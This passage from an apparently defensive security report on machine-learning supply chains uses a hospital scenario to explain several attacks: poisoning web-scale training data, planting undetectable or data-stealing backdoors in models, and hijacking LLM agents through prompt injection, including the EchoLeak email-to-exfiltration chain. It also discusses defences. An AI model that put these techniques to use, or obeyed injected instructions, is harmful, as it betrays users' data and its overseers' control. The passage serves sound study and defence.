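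Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear when the test questions are about something else. Clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which makes the name the better explanation. Adding clean data also strengthened a backdoor in an image classifier that had no teacher model. With 500 poisoned digits, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 9.8% of test images of certain digits, rising to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean images. However, the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data closely, and unrelated instruction data weakened the German backdoor.

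### Getting poison into web-scale data

The partner laboratory is invited to contribute data, but an outsider who wants to poison a model trained on the web has to get documents into a data set that somebody else assembles. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed demonstration that this was feasible and identified two ways to do it.

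Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought some domains to count visitors, served no images, and estimated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, without changing any captions. The resulting model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended 60% of the time.

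The other method exploits the timing of Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers use as training data. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but the snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The bad text then stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way if account bans and limits on the rate of editing did not interfere. They also checked two of the image collections for signs of poisoning through expired domains and found none.

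Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked beyond these known sources to comment sections across the web. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on an average page would end up in training data by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
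- 5.5% of those survived the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training data set.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated posting software. The 0.13% figure may be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on real websites, and some sites have defences against automated posting that cannot be seen in a saved page. Combining this figure with the threshold of 250 is also risky, because the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, whereas the documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

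Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text containing comments that favoured one brand over a rival. Comments making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the largest model's preference for the brand by 19 percentage points, but this increase fell to 2.6 points after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

### Defences and what they assume about the attacker

Provenance records show where each item came from and whether it has since changed. For image lists, Carlini and colleagues proposed that the maintainer publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file does. Several large collections adopted the idea. Checking the hashes stops an attacker who later buys a domain from swapping in new images, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest maintainer or an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer first saw it. It also rejects images with harmless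 changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from one collection, only 1.1 million matched the originals, and websites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while editors review it. Both measures depend on editors recognising malicious changes. Neither kind of record would expose the partner laboratory, because its files do come from the laboratory and have carried false labels from the start. Good records would still help the hospital remove the laboratory's scans once the hospital became suspicious.

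Filtering relies on poisoned examples looking different from honest ones. Gibberish often does, but Graf and colleagues found that their planted comments passed quality filters about as often as genuine comments. They also tested rewriting, in which a model rephrases training text before another model learns from it. This removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but left about two-thirds of the false claims in recognisable form. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose that presented the attacker's rule as documentation.

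If a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, a filter also has to catch nearly all of them. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get past a filter that removes a share r of the poison must submit 250 / (1 − r). A filter that catches 99% raises the requirement to 25,000, which is hard to write by hand but easier with a language model. Some detectors come with mathematical guarantees, but only under certain conditions. The guarantee in *RPP* (2026), for example, covers only triggers above a certain size. The attacks tested with smaller triggers mostly lost their effect, so this gap may matter less in practice.

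Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, works only against attackers who reuse material. When Graf and colleagues deduplicated whole documents, it did not change how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was on a different page. An attacker can also vary the wording, as Hu and colleagues did by generating documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles.

According to Anthropic, testing after training has an advantage because the attacker must commit to the poison first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. But ordinary tests find a backdoor only if they include the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean models on general benchmarks. Training a trial model on a suspicious batch alone can also mislead, as the German experiment shows, because the backdoor may appear only after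 the batch is combined with the rest of the data. The hospital would do better to compare a model trained with the laboratory's scans to one trained without them, although even this would miss a mark that nobody thought to test.

Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. It worked slowly in Souly and colleagues' additional experiments, and it removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. It had almost no effect on the strongest agent backdoor, which succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first round of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, whatever triggered them. This check works only if the harmful act is recognisable, as a command to download and run an unknown program usually is. It would not catch a false report of healthy tissue, which looks like any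 other diagnosis.

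## Trainers who plant backdoors or carry off the training data

The partner laboratory can only contribute examples and rely on training to turn them into the behaviour it wants. Whoever controls the training can also change the procedure, edit the finished parameters and work directly with every record. The hospital gives up some of this control if the cloud provider trains its model, if it runs a contractor's training code on its own data, or if it starts from a base model that a stranger trained. The untrusted party can then plant a backdoor or use the model to carry patients' records out of the hospital.

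A customer normally accepts a model if it is accurate on test examples that the trainer has not seen. A model altered by either attack can pass this test, because a large network can learn much more than its intended task requires.

### Backdoors that pass an accuracy test

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who specifies a network's layers, has someone else train it, and accepts the result if it reaches a target accuracy on a private test set. The malicious trainer cannot see the test set or change the layers, but may add training examples, alter settings or set parameters by hand.

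In their main experiment, the researchers used a data set of 8,612 images to train a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of training images with a trigger the size of a sticky note on the sign, and labelled the marked stop signs as speed limits. They tried three triggers.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean images | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
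|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer with a target of 85% would have accepted all three networks. A more careful customer might have questioned the bomb version, whose accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A backdoor can leave even less evidence. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, where the trigger was one bright pixel, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

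Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US signs, kept its early layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than one built from a US network without a backdoor, but only 61.6% on images with the trigger. The attacker could strengthen the backdoor before releasing the US network by amplifying the neurons that respond only to the trigger. Amplifying them twentyfold reduced accuracy to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean ones.

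### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Those neurons are a clue for anyone who examines the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a trainer could leave no usable clue at all. They consider a classifier that answers +1 or −1, and compare an honest training algorithm with a malicious pair of algorithms:

- Train produces an honest classifier h.
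- Backdoor produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. This is much harder to achieve against an examiner who has the parameters and the training data than against one who can only query the model.

For query access, the trigger is a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The trainer builds a signature checker into the network that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails, and the network returns the original classifier's answer. To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces the rest of the input with a valid signature of the message,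 and the network gives whatever answer the attacker has chosen. In a scan, the signature could occupy the lowest bits of a few hundred pixels, where a radiologist would not see the change.

If the signature has 256 bits and only one value is valid for each scan, the chance that a billion random test scans include a valid one is about 1 in 10^68. More accuracy testing therefore won't help, and neither will choosing the tests cleverly, because finding an input that activates the backdoor means forging a signature. Each scan also needs its own signature, so a hospital that caught one altered scan could not use it to make another.

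The proof works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption. The construction does not hide the checker itself, so someone with full access to the model might notice it, but they still could not trigger the backdoor.

For full access, Goldwasser and colleagues worked with a simpler kind of network, which has one hidden layer:

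h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. A malicious trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to x shifts every product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every cosine in the sum and therefore the sign of the answer.

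Detecting the false distribution requires solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as the lattice problems behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A second construction, for networks with a more common type of neuron, relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis. In both constructions, the trainer uses the customer's data and the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The attacker's key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key.

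This result is still some way from the models that companies sell. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that people without the key to the cosine construction can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the attacker's. They built a backdoor for deep networks that no one could reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power. It requires a fixed random first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances. Unlike the key to the cosine construction, its key makes clearly different inputs produce almost the same output.

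Other papers study more ordinary models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in modern image classifiers that withstood selected defences in tests, but does not prove them undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a proof that extends to language models, but relies on a form of program scrambling that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

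The result for query access has no such restriction on the type of model. If the provider trains the hospital's model and keeps it on its own servers, the hospital can never rule out a backdoor by testing the model.

This may be a real difference between trainers and data contributors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoned data alone cannot plant a trigger this strong. An ordinary training algorithm has to learn the trigger from examples, so the trigger must be a rule that an efficient algorithm can learn, and a cryptographic check is not such a rule. The argument applies when the attacker has no influence over the architecture, settings or random numbers, which is true of the partner laboratory but not of the contractor.

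### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Most removal methods have to find the backdoor first. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, presents a method for language models that works only once the defender knows the trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reply to the 2022 result with methods that do not need to detect the backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

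The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. Each of the three answers has about an 85% chance of being correct, so all three are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, an error becomes very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted P's answer for one particular sum gains nothing, because the user probably never sends P that sum.

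The defender replaces a suspicious input to the model with several random ones that each look like ordinary data, then combines the model's answers. This works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs only query access to the model and need not assume anything about it, because the assumption is about the true labels. There is no obvious reason to expect such structure in medical scans, so the hospital cannot yet rely on this defence.

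A simpler method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on several noisy copies of an input and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how much the attacker changes each input. But an attacker who expects it can make larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs around a chosen one, so that the answers for the noisy copies are wrong too.

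### Training code that hides data in the model

A contractor can steal training data without direct access to it. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a customer who runs someone else's training code on a secure machine with no outside connection. Only the finished model leaves the machine, so the code hides the data in the model. This attack belongs in the cell for confidentiality attacks through training, which Biggio and Roli left empty in the same year.

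In the simplest method, the trainer trains the model normally and then overwrites the lowest bits of each parameter, which barely affect the model's answers, with training data. A model with ℓ parameters and b spare bits in each can hold ℓ × b bits of this data. With 10 million parameters and one spare bit in each, that is 1.25 megabytes. If a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis take up 100 bytes, the model could carry the details of 12,500 patients.

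The actual capacity was much larger, because each parameter in the experiments was a 32-bit number and the researchers could usually overwrite 18 to 22 of those bits before accuracy dropped noticeably. One model that sorted newsgroup posts had 2.6 million parameters and held about 57 million bits of compressed text, or 70% of its training data. Its accuracy was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for the version without the hidden text. Models that store parameters in fewer bits can hide less in each one, but large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

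The hospital could erase this message by rounding the parameters, for the same reason that the attacker could overwrite them. Song and colleagues also found methods that rounding would not reliably stop. In one, the code adds a penalty during training that pushes each parameter to be positive or negative according to a secret bit. The penalty looks much like regularization, an ordinary penalty that discourages overly complicated models.

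Another method works even if the attacker can only query the finished model. The training code adds artificial images whose labels encode the secret data, and the network memorises them. The attacker later submits the same images and reads the data from the labels the model returns. Song and colleagues hid 17 photographs of faces in a model that classified people as male or female, using 170,000 artificial images, about three times the number of real ones. Each answer gave one bit, so each photograph took 10,000 queries. Accuracy fell from 97.44% to 96.94%. The attacker would need only a clinic's account to collect the data, although a limit on queries would slow the process.

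### Base models that capture later training data

The publisher of a base model finishes its work before the customer's data arrives, but can still prepare the model to capture that data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with a model's parameters so that fine-tuning would write individual training examples into them. Their "data trap" is a neuron with the output

h = max(0, w · x + b)

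The attacker sets w and b so that very few inputs activate the neuron. When an input x̂ does, a training step subtracts c · x̂ from w and c from b, where the number c depends on the size of the error and the learning rate. The attacker knows the original values and can therefore recover the input from the finished model:

x̂ = (w_before − w_after) / (b_before − b_after)

The trap also has to close after capturing one example, or later examples would blur it. In a simple network, the trap closes if the model misclassifies the captured input. The attacker can arrange this with probability 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so 64 well-adjusted traps would capture about 58 examples with ten classes and about 32 with two, such as tumour and healthy. Feng and Tramèr also built traps for larger image and text models and reconstructed dozens of fine-tuning examples. They tested only classification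 and only fine-tuning that updates the whole model.

The attacker needs access to the parameters to read the traps directly. With query access alone, the attacker could recover whole inputs from simple models and tell with 100% accuracy whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. In a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) found that poisoned base models make membership inference much easier for language models and for models that combine images and text.

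One possible defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. A smaller value of the parameter ε means a tighter limit and stronger protection. Developers often accept a loose limit, sometimes with ε above 9, because they expect real attacks to reveal much less than the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr's attack came close to that maximum, so a loose limit is unsafe if the customer does not trust the base model.

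Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, extracted fine-tuning data from language models using only queries. A malicious publisher trains its model to repeat prompts from its training data that begin with a given word when it receives a special instruction. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private examples, the same instruction produces the customer's prompts. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on sets of 5,000 examples. In the best realistic case, where the attacker knew nothing about the data, they recovered 76.3% of the prompts word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the opening words.

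The customer would have had little reason to suspect the altered models, because they scored about as well as the originals on a standard knowledge test. Zhang and colleagues tried several defences, including longer fine-tuning and differential privacy, and found none that worked well without making the model much less useful. They trace the problem to a common default setting that trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers during fine-tuning. This suggests that customers should train only on the answers where they can.

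### Auditing the code and isolating the machine

If the hospital runs a contractor's code itself, it can read the code first. Reading it would probably expose a program that overwrites the lowest bits of every parameter. It is less likely to expose a harmful penalty that resembles regularization, or artificial images that resemble data augmentation, the routine practice of adding altered copies of training examples. Some code is also secret, and reading code doesn't show whether a base model's parameters were altered before the hospital downloaded it.

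If the hospital distrusts the provider, trusted hardware can help. An early design is CalTrain, which Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) describe in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*. It works as follows:

1. The data owners agree on the training code and use remote attestation to check that an isolated area of the provider's processor is running it.
2. They send encrypted data, and give the keys only to the isolated area.
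3. The system trains the model and stores a fingerprint of each training example, linked to its contributor.
4. If the model later makes a suspicious error, investigators use the fingerprints to find the training examples behind it.

In a test with poisoned data from an earlier attack, the fingerprints identified the bad examples and the people who had supplied them. The hospital could use such a system against its partner laboratory as well as its provider.

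The processors of the time reserved only 128 megabytes for isolated work, so CalTrain ran only the network's first layers there and the rest in ordinary memory, which exposes the later layers to a malicious provider. The prototype also assumed remote attestation because of a licensing problem, and the design assumes that Intel had fixed the known vulnerabilities in its hardware.

Even perfect isolation would not stop Song and colleagues' attack, which already assumes a secure machine. So the hospital still has to decide whether the attested code is safe.

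### Proving that training was done as specified

A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital check the provider's work without trusting special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and starting parameters without revealing them. It then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and proves that all of them hold. The proof is quick to check but takes a lot of computation to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for longer, often uses random numbers, and carries its state from one step to the next.

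The first figure in the table comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports the second for its own system, and the third comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Both fine-tuning systems use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the base model unchanged. The hardware and settings differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

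| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step of an image network | About 15 minutes |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step of a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |

According to Xia and colleagues, a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. Proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning run that normally takes two to four minutes would therefore take about 34 to 69 hours. A hospital might accept that delay for a small diagnostic model it rarely updates, but proving the full pretraining of a large language model is still impractical.

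Cheaper checks give weaker assurance. The hospital could pay several providers to run the same training and compare the results, which works if at least one of them is honest. It could also rerun parts of the training from saved copies of the model, but this gives only statistical evidence.

Several of the attacks remain possible even with a complete proof. The proof has to cover the random numbers, or the provider could plant the cosine backdoor while following every other instruction. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers or that several independent servers generate them. They also point out that the approach suits customers who rent only computing power. A hospital that hires a contractor for its expertise may have no specification of its own to check the work against. A proof that fine-tuning began from a particular public model does not show whether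 that model already contained a backdoor or data traps. Nor does a proof stop a provider that can read the records from copying them.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the final parameters, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model scores on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training had lasted. Because the trainer commits before seeing the texts, it cannot tune the model to them or substitute a better one for the test. But the proof certifies only the score, which would be the same for a model with a signature backdoor as for a clean one.

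## Inputs built to make a hosted model fail

Suppose the hospital's contractor, its partner laboratory and its provider are all honest, so the model has no backdoor and the provider runs it as agreed. A clinic employee can still alter a scan so that the model gets it wrong. If the hospital adds a language model that reads websites, a stranger can attempt something similar with a web page. Both are attacks on behavioural integrity at inference time. The attacker looks for inputs that the model handles badly despite honest training, without changing the model itself.

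### The smallest change that alters an answer

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, define it as the solution to a minimisation problem. If O(x) is the label that the model gives to an input x, the adversarial example is:

x* = x + δ, where δ is the smallest z such that O(x + z) ≠ O(x)

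The formula leaves out the requirement that a person would still give x* the original label. Replacing a scan of a tumour with a scan of healthy tissue also changes the model's answer, but the new answer is right. Keeping the change small is one way to rule out such cases.

A linear model shows why small changes can be enough. It computes a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b from features xᵢ and reports a tumour if the score is positive. Suppose the features are 1,000 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight wᵢ is either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, or 2% of the scale, darkening it where the weight is positive and brightening it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and together they lower it by 2. A scan that scored 1.5, which the logistic function converts to an 82% probability of a tumour, now scores −0.5, or 38%.

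Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by 0.02 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.06. A model can therefore perform well on noisy scans and still fail on a deliberately altered one. The smallest equal change per feature that brings the score to zero is |s| / Σ|wᵢ|, here 1.5 / 100 = 0.015.

Deep networks are not linear, so no such formula gives the exact answer. Attackers usually approximate the answer with gradients, which measure how strongly each input feature affects the output. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, which a clinic that sees only diagnoses does not have.

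### Attacking a hosted classifier through a substitute

Papernot and colleagues got around this obstacle by training their own model. Their attacker can send inputs to a hosted classifier and see the labels it returns, but knows nothing about its design or training data. The attacker starts with a few plausible inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and trains a local substitute on the returned labels. The attacker then concentrates new queries on directions in which the substitute's output is changing. Random queries did not produce a working substitute.

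The attacker knows the substitute model's parameters, so they can compute adversarial examples for it and send them to the hosted model. For this attack, the substitute's boundaries between labels only have to roughly match the hosted model's. A copy meant to replace the paid service would need to be more accurate.

A model hosted by the start-up MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples, one hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19%, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to attack the Amazon and Google models. Those queries would have cost 40 cents at the minimum price Google set for predictions that its customers sold.

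The errors transferred because the two models had similar boundaries, and Papernot and colleagues found that the models' gradients were correlated. In the linear example, suppose the substitute has the correct sign for 800 of the 1,000 weights. The 800 correct moves lower the hosted model's score by 1.6 and the 200 wrong ones raise it by 0.4, so the attack still lowers it by 1.2. Errors also transferred between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. Transfer weakens defences that only make the hosted model's gradients hard to use, because those defences do not affect the substitute.

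The researchers attacked models that the services had trained for them in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which reports a later attack on Google's Cloud Vision, points out that the earlier Google service was meant for training on a customer's own data, whereas Google had trained Cloud Vision on its own large collection. The 2016 rates are too old to indicate how a current commercial classifier would perform. The robustness figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 concern prompt injection against language models, where resistance has improved greatly but remains incomplete.

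### Why a language model can mistake data for an instruction

A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, whereas a database program can receive a command and a customer's name through separate fields, so it never executes the name. Zhou and colleagues rank the developer's instructions first, then the user's message, then text from third parties. But the labels that mark who wrote what are also tokens, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give them.

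The instruction in a prompt injection attack can come from a user or from an outsider's document. Many instructions in outside documents have a legitimate use, so deleting them all would not work. A medical website tells patients how to take a drug, and a user may ask an assistant to do what a colleague's email requests. The model has to judge from the context who gave an instruction and whether the user wants it carried out.

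Unlike a change to a scan, an injected instruction does not need to be small to go unnoticed. Users often see only the model's final answer, so the attack can stay hidden as long as that answer looks normal.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. Researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose them. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, became public in June 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's entry for it, describes a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the chain in general terms:

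1. The attacker sends an email to someone in the organisation.
2. Copilot retrieves the email as material for an answer.
3. Copilot follows text in the email as an instruction and gathers other internal data.
4. The data leaves the organisation inside a request that the attacker can observe.

Copilot is supposed to retrieve emails, so nothing has gone wrong by the second step. The third step is a failure of behavioural integrity, and the fourth leads to a loss of confidentiality. This helps explain why NIST lists prompt injection under several objectives. If Copilot had lacked either access to the other data or a way to send it out, the same email might have caused nothing worse than a strange answer.

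EchoLeak did not require the victim to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, that did require a click on a link. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak's record in the GCVE vulnerability database lists the affected product as an exclusively hosted service, so the provider can repair it for everyone at once, but customers cannot inspect the repair.

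A similar, later flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack sent stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against the public. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another command injection that could disclose information.

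### How often injections succeed in 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring public competition to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

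Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real outsiders seldom know this much, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single step. For an attacker who can keep trying, however, the rate per attempt is too reassuring. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

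P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from the competition therefore also gives results for 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, in which Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If all scenarios were equally difficult, the formula would give about 3%. The lower measured rate suggests that successful attacks cluster in a few weak spots. The table adds figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

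| Model | Who published the figure | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 8.5% |

The two companies' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven percentage points, so it would be wrong to compare Astra directly with Opus 5. Comparisons within each company's figures are safer, and both sets show large improvements between generations. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the same external benchmark.

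The software around a model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 tests of a browser agent, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, that result would be statistically compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

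### Training the model to resist

One type of defence teaches the model to recognise and ignore injected instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's internal test, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. That is an 18-fold improvement, while the improvement on the Gray Swan benchmark was about threefold. The tests measure different things, but a model is also likely to do best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

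Retraining a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools, then retrained one copy on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other model. The same pattern appeared in three of four setups. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few techniques.

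The PIPETTE system rewards an attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on a public set of agent tasks. Attackers who revised their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

A defence can also reduce attacks by making the agent less useful. The detector PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needs. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks. Without an attack, the PIPETTE-trained model completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original model.

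### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

The other approach limits what can happen if an injection fools the model. CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, and never reads untrusted text. The second reads that text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules.

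With suitable rules, this kind of system would break the EchoLeak chain at its third or fourth step. An email could not add a search for internal documents to the plan, and the software could refuse to send internal data to an outside address. These protections work however persuasively the email is worded, as long as someone has written the right rules and the software enforces them correctly.

Rules cannot check whether everything the model writes is true. If a website gives a false dose for a drug, the hospital's assistant might repeat it in an ordinary answer without taking any forbidden action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concludes that simple rule-based guardrails can prevent many violations in specialised agents without making the agents less useful, but that some requirements still need a model's judgement.

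*CaMeL*-style separation applies an older security principle. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recommends separating instructions from data, giving each tool only the access it needs, and controlling where information flows. It also explains why it is hard to prove that an agent is safe. A cryptographic proof rests on a precise assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and it is unclear what the corresponding assumption about an agent should be.

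The hospital can use both approaches. It normally has to rely on the provider to train a more resistant model, but because it develops its own application, it can decide which records and tools the model may use. Customers of a finished product such as Copilot have less control because the provider also designs the application.

### What a proof says about guardrails

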